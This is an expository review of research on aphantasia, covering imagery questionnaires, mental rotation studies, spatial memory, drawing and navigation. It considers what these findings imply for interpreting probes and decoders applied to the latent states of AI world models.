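# Spatial reasoning in aphantasia and its bearing on probes of AI world models

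## What are aphantasia, world models and probes?

Aphantasia is the absence, or near absence, of voluntary visual imagery. People with aphantasia may know what was on their breakfast table this morning, but they report that nothing appears when they try to picture it. Yet most of them can look at drawings of two angular objects and judge, about as accurately as other people, whether one is the other rotated. Psychologists had long supposed that this judgement depends on rotating a mental image. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips (2025) calls the mismatch between report and performance "the puzzle of aphantasia".

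The puzzle matters to some AI researchers because they look for pictures inside world models, which are AI systems that learn to represent the state of an environment and predict how it will change. To find out what a world model has learned, researchers examine the numbers inside it, sometimes by training a second network to draw the scene from them. If people can reason about space while reporting no mental pictures, it is unclear what researchers should conclude from finding a picture in a world model, or from failing to find one.

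### Aphantasia and how researchers measure it

The first systematic study is Francis Galton's *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880). Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table and describe the brightness, sharpness and colouring of the picture that came to mind. He began with scientific friends and was astonished when most of them said they had no such pictures. He later ranked the replies of 100 men by vividness. The man in last place wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." The man ranked 98th had no mental pictures either, though he remembered well where a word stood on a page. Galton also noticed that people without imagery could describe scenes in lifelike detail, and that some painted to the standard of the Royal Academy. He guessed that other modes of thought, chiefly linked to the sense of movement, had replaced imagery in these people.

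In 2010 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described a 65-year-old man who lost his mental imagery after a heart procedure. After a magazine article about the case, more than twenty people wrote in to say they had never had any. *Lives without imagery* (Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala, 2015) surveyed 21 of them and proposed the name "aphantasia", from *phantasia*, Aristotle's term for imagination. Twelve of the 21 reported no voluntary imagery at all and nine reported very little. The definition includes the word "voluntary" because 17 had images in dreams and ten had involuntary flashes of imagery while awake. The participants could count the windows in their homes, a task that normally calls up an image, and said they relied on "knowledge", "memory" or "subvisual" models. The sample was self-selected and 19 of the 21 were men, so it is a poor guide to who has aphantasia.

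Nearly all later studies identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents picture four scenes and rate four details of each, making 16 items. In one scene they think of a friend or relative whom they often see, and one of the details they rate is "the exact contour of face, head, shoulders and body". A rating of 1 means no image, only the knowledge that one is thinking of the person. A rating of 5 means an image as clear and vivid as normal sight. The total therefore runs from 16 to 80. (Marks's original scale ran the other way, and this still causes trouble. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, excluded 17 respondents for unclear answers, such as top scores that made sense only on the old scale.)

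Researchers disagree on how low a score must be to count as aphantasia. Some include only people who score 16, the minimum, while others set the limit at 23, 25, 30 or 32. Dawes and colleagues explain that a person who rates every item "vague and dim" scores 32. However, Phillips points out that a person can also score 32 by reporting moderately clear images on eight items (rated 3) and no image on the other eight (rated 1).

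Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend on the cutoff score. In *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024) tested 3,049 people without telling them in advance that the study concerned imagery. On the VVIQ, 1.2% scored 16 and another 3.0% scored between 17 and 32. When they pooled their data with earlier surveys, bringing the total to 9,063 people, the figures were 0.9% and 3.3%. In *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery*, Takahashi and colleagues studied 2,871 people in Japan and found only two who scored 16 (0.07%), but 103 who scored between 17 and 32 (3.6%). The estimates from the two studies are similar under the broad criterion but differ more than tenfold under the strict one. Asking people directly whether they lack imagery gives a higher figure. In one American survey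 covered by *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024), 8.9% of adults identified themselves as lacking imagery, but only 1.5% had correspondingly low VVIQ scores.

The common estimate of 1 to 4% is reasonable, but its upper end includes people with faint imagery. Experimental groups selected with a limit of 32 may also include people with some imagery, so their results cannot establish what someone with none can do. In practice, many samples score close to the minimum of 16. The 267 people with aphantasia in the study by Dawes and colleagues averaged 17.94, and 70% of them scored exactly 16. The main comparison group averaged 58.12.

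### The mental rotation task

Much of the puzzle comes from a task in Shepard and Metzler (1971), *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects were the same shape at different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could without making mistakes. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images because participants might otherwise have spotted a feature that only one object had and answered without comparing orientations.

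Participants answered wrongly only 3.2% of the time, so the interest lies in how long they took. For matching pairs, the average response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average rate was roughly 60° per second, so that as an approximation:

response time ≈ 1 second + (angle ÷ 60° per second)

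A real object turning at a steady speed would produce the same pattern, because it must pass through every orientation on the way and takes twice as long to turn twice as far. There is no obvious reason why comparing verbal descriptions would. Shepard and Metzler also compared objects rotated flat on the page, like a clock hand, with objects rotated in depth, which changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. Depth rotations took no longer, which suggests that participants were working with a three-dimensional object rather than the lines on the card. Participants said they imagined one object turning until it matched the other, although Shepard and Metzler urged caution about such reports.

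The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* describes two alternatives to the idea that people turn a mental image: they compare the objects piece by piece, or larger angles require more eye movements between the two drawings. Later versions of the task ruled out the eye-movement explanation by showing participants a single tilted letter to compare with memory. But people who have been blind from birth also take longer at larger angles when they do such tasks, presumably by imagining touch or movement. A rising response time is therefore good evidence that some process takes longer the further an object has to turn, but much weaker evidence that the process involves a visual image.

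### Object imagery and spatial imagery

Object imagery concerns how things look, while spatial imagery concerns where things are, how they are oriented and how they move. If a red chair stands to the left of a desk and faces the window, its colour, the grain of its wood and the shine on its back belong to object imagery. Its position beside the desk and the direction it faces belong to spatial imagery. Somebody walking round the room in the dark could learn the chair's position and direction, but not its colour.

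Shape is hard to classify because it has both object and spatial aspects. Phillips treats how a shape looks from a particular viewpoint as part of object imagery, and its underlying structure, which can be felt as well as seen, as spatial.

Evidence for the distinction between object and spatial imagery comes from patients with brain damage who lost one kind and kept the other. The Object-Spatial Imagery Questionnaire measures both kinds. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "My images are very colourful and bright" (object) or "I am a good Tetris player" (spatial). The VVIQ does not separate the two. Respondents compare their images of things such as faces, clothes, skies and shop fronts with ordinary sight. A score of 16 therefore means that someone reports no object imagery, but they may still have spatial imagery. Shepard and Metzler's task depends only on the arrangement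 of the cubes, not on their colour or texture.

### World models and their latent states

The term "world model" has no single agreed meaning, as Oh (2026) acknowledges in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. The core idea is an internal simulator that an AI agent can use to try out actions before taking them. Kim (2026) gives three requirements in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*. The system must hold a state that summarises more of the world than the current observation. That state must change over time in a way that predicts what comes next. If an agent is acting, the state must also reflect the consequences of its actions.

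Most current systems keep this summary in a latent state, a vector of numbers usually written z. At each moment t, an encoder turns an observation oₜ, such as a video frame, into a latent state zₜ. A predictor then takes zₜ and an action aₜ and estimates the next latent state, written ẑₜ₊₁, where the hat marks an estimate. Repeating the prediction step lets the model estimate states further into the future without new observations.

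How much of a scene's appearance z retains depends a good deal on the model's training objective. There are two main kinds of objective.

- **Pixel reconstruction.** A decoder turns the latent state back into a frame, ôₜ, and training reduces the difference between that frame and the real one. In its simplest form the quantity to reduce is ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖², the squared error summed over all pixels. Every leaf on a background tree adds to the error, whether or not it matters to the task.
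- **Latent prediction.** Training reduces ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder produces from the next real frame. No pixels enter the comparison, so the model is free to drop details that do not help prediction.

A model of the second kind is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A well-known weakness of this approach is that the encoder can give every frame the same latent state, which makes prediction perfect but the model useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding a second term to the training objective, which pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model summarises each frame in 192 numbers and plans by searching for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal image. Because it does not have to generate images,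 it is an obvious machine counterpart to a person who solves spatial problems without reporting mental pictures. Its latent states may still contain information about appearance, since the model is free to discard visual details but does not have to.

### Probes and decoders

To discover what a latent state contains, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to read one chosen quantity from it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits the method to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. The most common version is the linear probe:

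y = Wz + b

Here z is the latent state, y is the quantity of interest, W is a table of weights and b is a constant offset. If y is the position of a block on a table, given as two coordinates, and z has 192 numbers, then W has two rows of 192 weights, b has two entries, and the whole probe has 386 numbers. Researchers show the world model many scenes in which they know where the block is, record the latent states, and choose W and b to make the probe's errors as small as possible. The world model's weights don't change during this process, so the probe can only use information already in the latent states.

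They then score the probe on scenes that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always answers with the average position:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) ÷ (sum of squared errors of the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A probe that fails badly on new scenes can score far below zero. Scores also depend on how researchers divide the data between training and testing. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot control models, holds out whole episodes rather than individual frames. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one and tested on the other would look better than it is.

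A linear probe is kept simple because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the model. But it can miss information stored in a more complex form. When Maes and colleagues probed their model for the angle of a block, the correlation between the estimated and true angles was 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.990 with a small nonlinear network.

A decoder that draws the scene must output a value for every pixel, whereas the position probe outputs only two numbers. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder separately, on latent states from a model that had never had to reconstruct a frame, and it recovered the visible scene from a single set of 192 numbers. When it drew the model's predictions of future states, the overall layout was right but finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, were partly lost. Such drawings may make the latent state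 seem more detailed than it is, because a decoder trained on thousands of frames of the same block can learn what the block looks like and may need little more from the latent state than the block's position and orientation.

### Experiencing, containing and using

Perceptual content is information about appearance held in an internal state, whether or not anyone experiences it. Three separate questions arise about such content, and discussions of both aphantasia and AI tend to run them together. For the red chair they are:

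1. **Experiencing.** Does the person have an experience like seeing red? The VVIQ and other self-reports address this question.
2. **Containing.** Is there information in the brain, or in the latent state, from which a decoder or probe could recover that the chair is red?
3. **Using.** Does the information about red make any difference to how the person or system solves the task at hand?

Psychologists have drawn part of this distinction for decades. Phillips traces it to Ulric Neisser, who in 1970 separated imagery as an experience from imagery as a process. A report of no image from a person with aphantasia answers only the first question, and a successful probe answers only the second. The third needs a different kind of test, ideally a causal intervention in which researchers change or erase the information about colour and see whether the answer changes too.

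Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* that a probe can understate or overstate how well a model uses the information it contains. They trained JEPA models on a simulated world in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in hidden properties, including drag, which slows a gliding object down. In one model, a linear probe recovered drag much less accurately than a network given the raw observations, but the model's forecasts of glide distance fell with drag at almost exactly the correct rate. In another, a probe read drag from the latent state almost perfectly, but the model wrongly forecast that objects with more drag would glide further.

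## How well do people with aphantasia rotate objects and hold positions in mind?

Most people with aphantasia get about as many rotation problems right as typical imagers do, though they often take longer. They also seem to remember sequences of positions about as well, but the supporting studies are small. Finding out how they do it is harder, because quite different methods can lead to the same score.

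### Patient MX

The case of MX, a 65-year-old man, prompted the recent research on aphantasia. He had relied on visual images throughout his career as a quantity surveyor, but suddenly lost them after coronary angioplasty, a procedure that widens the arteries of the heart. In *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010), Zeman and colleagues reported that he rated himself as having almost no imagery, yet scored normally on standard tests of perception, visual imagery and visual memory.

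Mental rotation was one of the few tasks on which MX stood out. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) compares his results on pairs of block objects with those of ten people of similar age and occupation. MX was as accurate as they were, but slower. Their response times rose with the angle, as usual, except for a drop at 180°. His rose between 0° and 40°, then stayed roughly level up to 160°. Turning an image through those extra 120° at Shepard and Metzler's average rate of 60° per second would have added two seconds. He said he compared the angles of the two objects by eye, which the task allows because both drawings stay on the screen until the participant answers.

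Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues (2022) tested him again several years later in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*. He still reported no imagery, and his response times on block pairs still showed no clear relationship with the angle. He got 61% of the pairs right, against an average of 66% for 13 comparison participants, a gap that chance could easily produce. But both scores were low, since guessing would have earned 50%, and the comparison scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 percentage points. Someone with moderately impaired rotation could have scored within that range, so the similar accuracy on this test is only weak evidence that he rotates objects as well as other people.

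Zhao and colleagues then gave MX, who was 71, a task he could not solve by comparing two drawings. A single capital letter (F, L, P or R) appeared for half a second, either upright or tilted by up to 150°. He had to press one button if the letter was normal and another if it was a mirror image. Over 960 trials he was as accurate as 11 men of similar age and IQ, scoring 96.3% to their 95.5% on normal letters and 94.2% to their 93.7% on mirrored ones.

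This time his response times rose steadily with the tilt. He took an average of 136 milliseconds longer on tilted normal letters than on upright ones, almost the same as the other men (138). Tilting mirrored letters slowed him by only 94 milliseconds, compared with 197 for the other men, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Researchers also recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people judge tilted letters, the voltage over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, becomes more negative the further the letter is tilted, starting about a third of a second after the letter appears. Researchers call this the rotation-related negativity and treat it as a brain signature of mental rotation. In MX, the voltage followed the tilt closely for normal letters, with a correlation of −0.97. For mirrored letters the correlation was 0.42,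 which is opposite to the expected direction and far from significant. The comparison group showed the signature for both kinds of letter.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that MX can rotate a familiar shape in his mind without a conscious picture of it, and that he solves mirrored letters in some other way. They also argue that the contrast is evidence against the suggestion that MX has ordinary images but isn't aware of them, because the signature should then have appeared for both kinds of letter.

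The evidence for this argument is thin. Each correlation is based on only five angles in one man. The difference between MX and the comparison group on mirrored letters was significant only in a one-sided test (p = .036). The more usual two-sided test would give about .07. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they calculated the signature by averaging many trials. It would therefore disappear if MX rotated the letters at different moments on different trials, or switched between methods.

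It is safer to conclude that the shape of the response-time curve depends on something other than whether a person reports images, because the same man, who reports none, produced a nearly flat curve on blocks and an ordinary slope on letters.

### Comparing groups

MX lost his imagery late in life, possibly through brain damage too slight for a scan to detect, but most people with aphantasia have never had imagery. Pounder, Jacob and colleagues compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia and 20 typical imagers of similar age and estimated IQ (*Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, 2022). They recruited the aphantasia group from online forums and accepted VVIQ scores up to 25, but 17 of the 20 scored the minimum of 16, while the typical imagers averaged 63.8. Pounder and colleagues told all participants to keep their hands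 and heads still, since gestures help people solve spatial problems.

#### Rotation

Participants judged 96 pairs of ten-cube objects at angles of 40°, 85° or 220° (140° by the shorter route). The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and larger angles slowed both to a similar degree. The aphantasia group was slower overall, but the difference did not reach the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = .07).

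Only about half of the "different" pairs were mirror images, whereas all of Shepard and Metzler's were. Participants could have solved some of the non-mirror pairs without comparing orientations, which makes equal accuracy a little less impressive.

When Pounder and colleagues excluded the three people who had scored above 16 on the VVIQ, the slower responses of the remaining 17 became significant (p = .03). This is weak evidence that rotation slows down only when imagery is completely absent, because the gap grew from about 0.6 to about 0.75 standard deviations, a small change for a sample this size. Pounder and colleagues also advise caution, because they reran all their tests on this subgroup and running more tests makes false positives more likely.

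The blog post *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* describes people with aphantasia as "much slower" in this study, by up to about 25%. That may be right, but a group of 20 and a p-value of .07 are not enough to establish it.

#### Holding positions in mind

The Spatial Span task tests memory for positions directly. White squares on a screen change colour one after another, and the participant then touches them in the same order. The sequences grow from two squares to as many as nine. Both groups had a median span of seven. The aphantasia group touched a wrong square 14.1 times on average and the typical imagers 13.2 times, but the difference was not significant.

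A non-significant difference is not the same as no difference, so Pounder and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. In this case the Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the groups do not differ ÷ probability of the data if they do

For the three Spatial Span measures (span length and two error counts), the Bayes factors in favour of no group difference were 2.60, 2.95 and 2.98. A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and Pounder and colleagues class values between 1 and 3 as weak evidence. A reader who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should end up 72% to 75% confident that the groups do not differ.

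The 95% confidence interval for the true difference in errors runs from about three fewer in aphantasia to about four and a half more, so the results are compatible with aphantasia increasing errors by a third. With 20 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times out of three.

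(The paper also contains some enormous Bayes factors, including one above 200 trillion for the absence of a group difference in rotation time. This cannot be evidence that the groups were equally fast, since the ordinary test of the same difference gave p = .07. The number probably reflects the strong effect of angle, which has nothing to do with aphantasia.)

MX did somewhat worse on a similar test, the Corsi block task, in which participants copy a sequence of taps on a set of blocks. Zhao and colleagues report that he managed a sequence of four, while the men they compared him with averaged 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This is another reason not to treat the Spatial Span result as final, although one low score from one person does not show a general problem with holding positions in mind.

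An experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo, described in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, provides some further support for intact spatial ability. They asked people to imagine pairs of things and make judgements about them. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower in every domain except spatial layout.

#### Moving things around

People with aphantasia are more likely to have problems when they have to keep rearranging what they hold in mind. In the One Touch Stockings of Cambridge task, participants see two arrangements of three coloured balls and work out in their heads the smallest number of moves that would turn one into the other. A six-move problem requires them to track a series of positions that never appear on the screen.

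Pounder and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, but the aphantasia group fell further behind in time as problems required more moves, a significant trend (p = .023). Tested separately, the delays at five and six moves had p-values of .012 and .013, which rose to .060 after correcting for multiple tests. The delay also varied a great deal between individuals. At least some people with aphantasia may use a method that works well on short problems but becomes laborious on long ones. However, the task also tests planning, so memory for positions may not be the cause.

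Pounder's doctoral thesis, *An exploration into aphantasia* (2021), reports a wider set of experiments, including tasks in which participants had to rotate an object or adopt another person's viewpoint. The groups again did not differ in accuracy or response time, but the aphantasia group's response times were more variable when participants judged figures seen from the front or the back. Pounder also identified four subgroups within the aphantasia sample with different patterns of performance. The sample is too small to establish these subgroups, but they suggest that the average may hide several different ways of managing without images.

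### Slower but more accurate

*Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024) reports the most surprising result. On each of two rotation tasks, a large group of people with aphantasia took longer but made fewer mistakes than a comparison group matched for age and gender. One task used pairs of block objects. In the other, participants saw a human figure in various orientations, holding a shape in each hand, and had to say which hand held the shape that matched the background. In both groups, response times and errors increased steadily with the angle of rotation.

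The figure task recorded response times, which an earlier study using a similar test had not. In that study, according to Pounder and colleagues, people with aphantasia were as accurate as others. The general pattern has been found before. In their review, Jin and colleagues found that people with aphantasia had equal or higher accuracy on mental rotation, and longer response times in several studies.

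Kay and colleagues also asked participants how they had solved the problems. Typical imagers mostly said they imagined the object turning or themselves in the figure's position. People with aphantasia more often described analytic strategies, in which they applied a rule. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024), a magazine article about the study, gives an example of a rule that people can apply without picturing the figure turning: if the figure has its back to you, its right hand is on your right.

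#### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

It does not follow that rules work better than images. People can usually become more accurate by slowing down, whatever method they use. Suppose that a single comparison of two objects gives the right answer 80% of the time. A person who answers after one comparison will be right on 80% of trials. A person who makes three independent comparisons and goes with the majority will be right on about 90%:

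0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The careful person takes about three times as long. Both people use the same method and are equally skilled, but one appears better at rotation.

Some evidence suggests that typical imagers in the study answered too hastily. According to Nautilus, they gave many more quick, wrong answers than people with aphantasia did, possibly because people lose track of an image's details when they rush to rotate it. Among typical imagers, slower individuals also tended to be more accurate, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how careful they were.

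Among people with aphantasia, by contrast, Kay and colleagues found that faster individuals were also more accurate. This pattern makes sense if they differed from one another mainly in skill, because skilled people tend to be both fast and accurate. It is evidence against caution being the whole explanation, but it does not rule out a difference in caution between the two groups. Everyone with aphantasia could have been more careful than the average typical imager, with the most skilled among them still answering fastest.

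One way to deal with the trade-off is to combine speed and accuracy in a single score. *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, a 2026 online study, did this for a different task, in which 48 people with aphantasia and 95 people without it compared how absent objects look, sound or feel. The aphantasia group was again generally slower and more accurate. The study then used a balanced integration score, which puts accuracy and response time on a common scale and subtracts one from the other. After this correction, the aphantasia group's reported advantage was for touch. Its extra accuracy on visual comparisons seems to have come from taking longer.

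The newest brain-imaging study of rotation also fits a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Neural correlates of mental rotation in aphantasia*, Paul, Roberts and colleagues (2026) scanned participants' brains while showing them pairs of block objects at 0°, 50°, 100° and 150°. People with aphantasia were no slower than the comparison group at any angle. They were equally accurate up to 100°, but less accurate at 150°. They may need more time to avoid mistakes on large rotations, and so make more of them when they keep pace with typical imagers.

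Paul and colleagues also found more activity in people with aphantasia in frontal and parietal regions and in the default mode network, which is usually more active when people are not concentrating on an external task. They suggest that these extra regions compensate for the missing images, but the scans alone cannot establish this because the added activity could equally reflect greater effort or a different method. They presented the work as a conference poster, and their abstract gives no sample size, so it is weak evidence for now.

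#### Rotation and vividness

The preprint *Mental Rotation is a weak measure of the propensity to visualise* tested whether people with more vivid mental images are better at mental rotation, as might be expected if typical imagers rotate pictures in their minds. Vividness was only weakly related to how much a change of viewpoint affected people's performance, and it did not predict how much they relied on mental rotation as a strategy.

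This agrees with older research on ability tests. Alfredo Campos notes that scores on rotation tests correlate only weakly with the vividness of mental imagery. They correlate at 0.40 to 0.55 with scores on other spatial tests, such as imagining folding a piece of paper. A high score on a rotation test is therefore better evidence of spatial skill than of vivid imagery.

The preprint also complicates the findings of Kay and colleagues. Its participants did better overall when they used mental rotation than when they used non-visual strategies. If rotation is the better method and people with aphantasia tend not to use it, it becomes more likely that they were more accurate because they took more care.

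Findings about strategies also conflict. Kay and colleagues found that people with aphantasia preferred different strategies from people without it, whereas in the preprint vividness made no difference to how much people relied on rotation. Perhaps strategies change only at the very bottom of the vividness scale, where a general sample would have few participants. The disagreement could also come partly from wording, because someone who has never had a mental image may be reluctant to say they "rotate" objects, even if some spatial process in their mind does exactly that. Reeder, Pounder and colleagues argue that dividing strategies into "visual" and "verbal" leaves out other possibilities, including spatial ones.

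### What a rising response time proves

Some psychologists still treat response times that rise with the angle of rotation as the sign that people are rotating a mental image. In *Varieties of imagery and perception* (December 2025), participants took an average of 2,439 milliseconds on 90° rotations and 2,628 milliseconds on 135° rotations. The researchers concluded from this difference (p = .051) that their task did involve mental rotation.

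Studies of aphantasia make that inference harder to defend. The groups tested by Pounder and by Kay reported little or no imagery, but their response times still rose with the angle of rotation, as other people's do. MX solved block problems without the usual slope, so a person can get the right answers without it. He did show the slope on mirrored letters, but without the brain activity typical of rotation. Either people with aphantasia have images they are not aware of, or something other than a visual image can produce the slope.

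A process without images might also be slower and less accurate when the angle between two objects is larger. When the objects are close to the same orientation, each arm of one lies near the matching arm of the other on the screen. At larger angles the matching parts are further apart, some cubes disappear behind others, and left and right may change places. Anyone who compares the objects part by part, or applies a rule about left and right, then has more work to do and more chances to make a mistake.

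The slope may not require a steady rotation even in people who have imagery. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to compare block objects in virtual reality, and excluded four for atypical behaviour. Participants had to solve the problem mentally in one condition and could turn one of the objects with a thumbstick in the other. The object disappeared while it was turning, so that participants could not see the orientations in between, and a small ball moving round a ring showed how far it had turned.

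Average response times rose with the angle in both conditions. Yet participants with the thumbstick made only 1.05 turns per trial on average, and fewer than two even when the objects were 180° apart. They usually stopped turning with the objects still up to 45° out of line, and then answered about as quickly as when the objects had been aligned from the start. In both conditions, some answers at large angles were too fast to fit a fixed speed of rotation.

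Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can jump straight to roughly the right orientation. They propose that people then compare simple descriptions of the two shapes, such as the series of directions (up, left, back) that leads from one cube to the next. Even if no image turns smoothly through the angles between, mean response times will still increase with angle if larger angles more often require a second jump or make the first harder to choose.

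The evidence that people rotate objects in jumps comes mainly from the thumbstick condition, and having a thumbstick may have changed how people approached the problem. Response times in that condition were also about the same at 120° and 180°, instead of rising linearly with the angle. Khazoum and colleagues do not claim that people never rotate anything continuously.

Averages create a further problem, which Logie considers a common source of error in psychology. If half of a group has steeply rising response times and the other half has flat ones, the group average will still rise, and researchers may conclude that everybody is rotating. He gives an example from an experiment that compared people with high and low VVIQ scores. Both groups slowed down as the angle increased to about 100°. Beyond that point, the response times of the low scorers suggested a method that was no longer sensitive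 to the angle. (Accounts of this experiment differ. Logie describes the high scorers as faster, while Pounder and colleagues say that the groups differed in accuracy and not in speed.)

Better evidence of continuous rotation comes from an experiment the psychologist Lynn Cooper published in 1976, which Khazoum and colleagues describe. Cooper asked people to imagine a flat shape turning at a particular speed, then showed them a test shape partway through. They responded quickly if the test shape was in the orientation their imagined shape should have reached by then. Otherwise, they took longer the further it was from that orientation. This is hard to explain unless people were tracking an orientation as it changed, though they could have done this with spatial imagery alone, without a visual image. Cooper's method would therefore reveal more about people with aphantasia than measuring the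 slope again. Someone who only applies rules to the finished drawings would have no moving orientation to track, and should respond no faster when the test shape appears in the expected orientation.

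## Which tasks suffer, and which improve, without visual imagery?

Mental rotation and spatial span don't depend on colour or texture, which may be why people with aphantasia do well on them. When appearance matters more, the results are mixed. People with aphantasia draw fewer objects from memory, but put them in the right places, and they take longer to find their way through complicated virtual environments. They compare familiar things from memory at least as accurately as other people. There is inconclusive evidence that they lose less time than typical imagers on one kind of reasoning puzzle.

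### Drawing a room from memory

*Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing* (Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, 2020) compared 61 people with aphantasia (VVIQ scores of 25 or less) and 52 typical imagers (40 or more). Participants looked at photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room for ten seconds each, without knowing what the next task would be. They then drew each room from memory with a computer mouse, with no time limit. The kitchen had zebra-print chairs and a ceramic chef but no fridge or stove, so a drawing of a typical kitchen would not have scored well.

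Participants later copied the same photographs with the originals in view, which showed how much they would draw and how well they handled the mouse when they didn't have to remember anything. A total of 2,795 online workers scored the drawings.

| | Aphantasia | Typical imagers |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per room, drawn from memory | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Objects per room, copied | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| Memory drawings that used colour | 22% | 38% |
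| Memory drawings that included writing | 30% | 16% |
| Average error in horizontal position | 64 pixels | 61 pixels |
| Average error in vertical position | 65 pixels | 69 pixels |
| Average error in width | 23 pixels | 25 pixels |
| Average error in height | 27 pixels | 23 pixels |
| Memory drawings with an object that was not in the photograph | 3 of 176 | 14 of 152 |

The groups differed significantly in how many objects they drew from memory, how often they used colour or writing, and how often they added something false. They did not differ significantly in copying, or in the position and size of the objects they drew. Poor drawing skills or lack of effort therefore can't easily explain why people with aphantasia drew fewer objects. Many seem to have relied on words, and one wrote, "I had to remember a list of objects rather than the picture."

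The evidence for accurate positions is fairly good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in horizontal error runs from about 8 pixels in favour of the aphantasia group to 14 pixels against it, on photographs 500 pixels wide, and the aphantasia group's vertical errors were slightly smaller. However, these averages include only the objects that people drew. If people with aphantasia drew only the objects they remembered best, the averages would overstate how accurately they remembered positions across the whole room.

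The claim that people with aphantasia remembered less detail is weaker. The evidence is that they used less colour and spent less time on each drawing (71 seconds against 119). When scorers judged whether descriptions of shape, material and texture fitted each drawn object, about 42% fitted in both groups. Bainbridge and colleagues suspect that drawings made with a computer mouse are too crude for this test.

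Age may also have contributed to the difference in recall. The people with aphantasia were older on average (42 versus 32), and age can affect memory without affecting how well someone copies a picture.

### Missing memories or cautious reports?

Phillips argues that the people with aphantasia may have remembered just as much but been more reluctant to draw it. If two people have identical memories of the kitchen, but one draws everything that seems likely and the other only what seems certain, the second will draw fewer of the real objects and also fewer that were never there. Phillips therefore regards the low number of false additions as a "red flag" that the drawings may leave out things people remembered.

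Caution probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Typical imagers drew about 1.34 more real objects per room but only about 0.08 more false ones, counting each drawing with a false addition as one, or roughly 18 extra real objects for every extra false one. If the two groups remembered the rooms equally well, the people with aphantasia must have left out objects they would have got right about 95% of the time. That would be very cautious, although some may have just stopped drawing sooner.

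The mistakes fit either explanation. All three false additions in the aphantasia group were real objects from one of the other photographs, such as a ceiling fan that belonged in the kitchen. Several typical imagers added things that had not appeared in any photograph but would suit the room, such as a piano in the living room. These participants may have been guessing more freely, or their mental images may have included details they had never seen.

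A recognition test can reduce the problem, because people don't have to volunteer anything. Bainbridge and colleagues included one, and both groups recognised at least 96% of the photographs. But the test was too easy to reveal much, since the alternatives were entirely different rooms. A more informative test would show people two versions of the same kitchen, differing only in the pattern on the chairs, and make them choose the one they had seen, so that caution would not help or hurt their scores.

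Other memory studies leave the same question open. In *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, eyewitnesses with aphantasia gave less complete accounts than typical imagers but were no less accurate. Phillips puts the shortfall at 30% and makes the same objection. *Decreased associative processing and memory confidence in aphantasia* tested recognition of paired items, including objects paired with their positions on a screen. People with aphantasia gave fewer high-confidence correct answers. They may have weaker memories, even for positions, or they may be less willing to say they are sure.

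### Finding the way

Li, Coutrot and colleagues (2026), in *Aphantasia is associated with spatial memory and navigation difficulties*, tested navigation with the phone game Sea Hero Quest. Players study a map showing several destinations. The map then disappears, and they steer a boat to each destination in turn. The study's eight levels differed in the complexity of the route, the destinations and the type of map.

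Li and colleagues recruited 63 people with VVIQ scores below 32 and 99 people with scores from 33 to 80. They also compared each participant's performance with that of 1,203 to 246,329 other players of similar age and gender. Matching by age matters because age affects how quickly people play.

People with aphantasia took substantially longer than both comparison groups on the difficult levels, but not on the training or easy levels. They also rated their spatial ability and memory lower. The easy levels are weak evidence of equal ability, however, because differences may be hard to detect when almost everyone finishes quickly.

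Li and colleagues conclude that visual imagery is central to navigation when people have to recall complex visual information. But the difficult levels were harder in several ways at once, so the cause of the delay is unclear.

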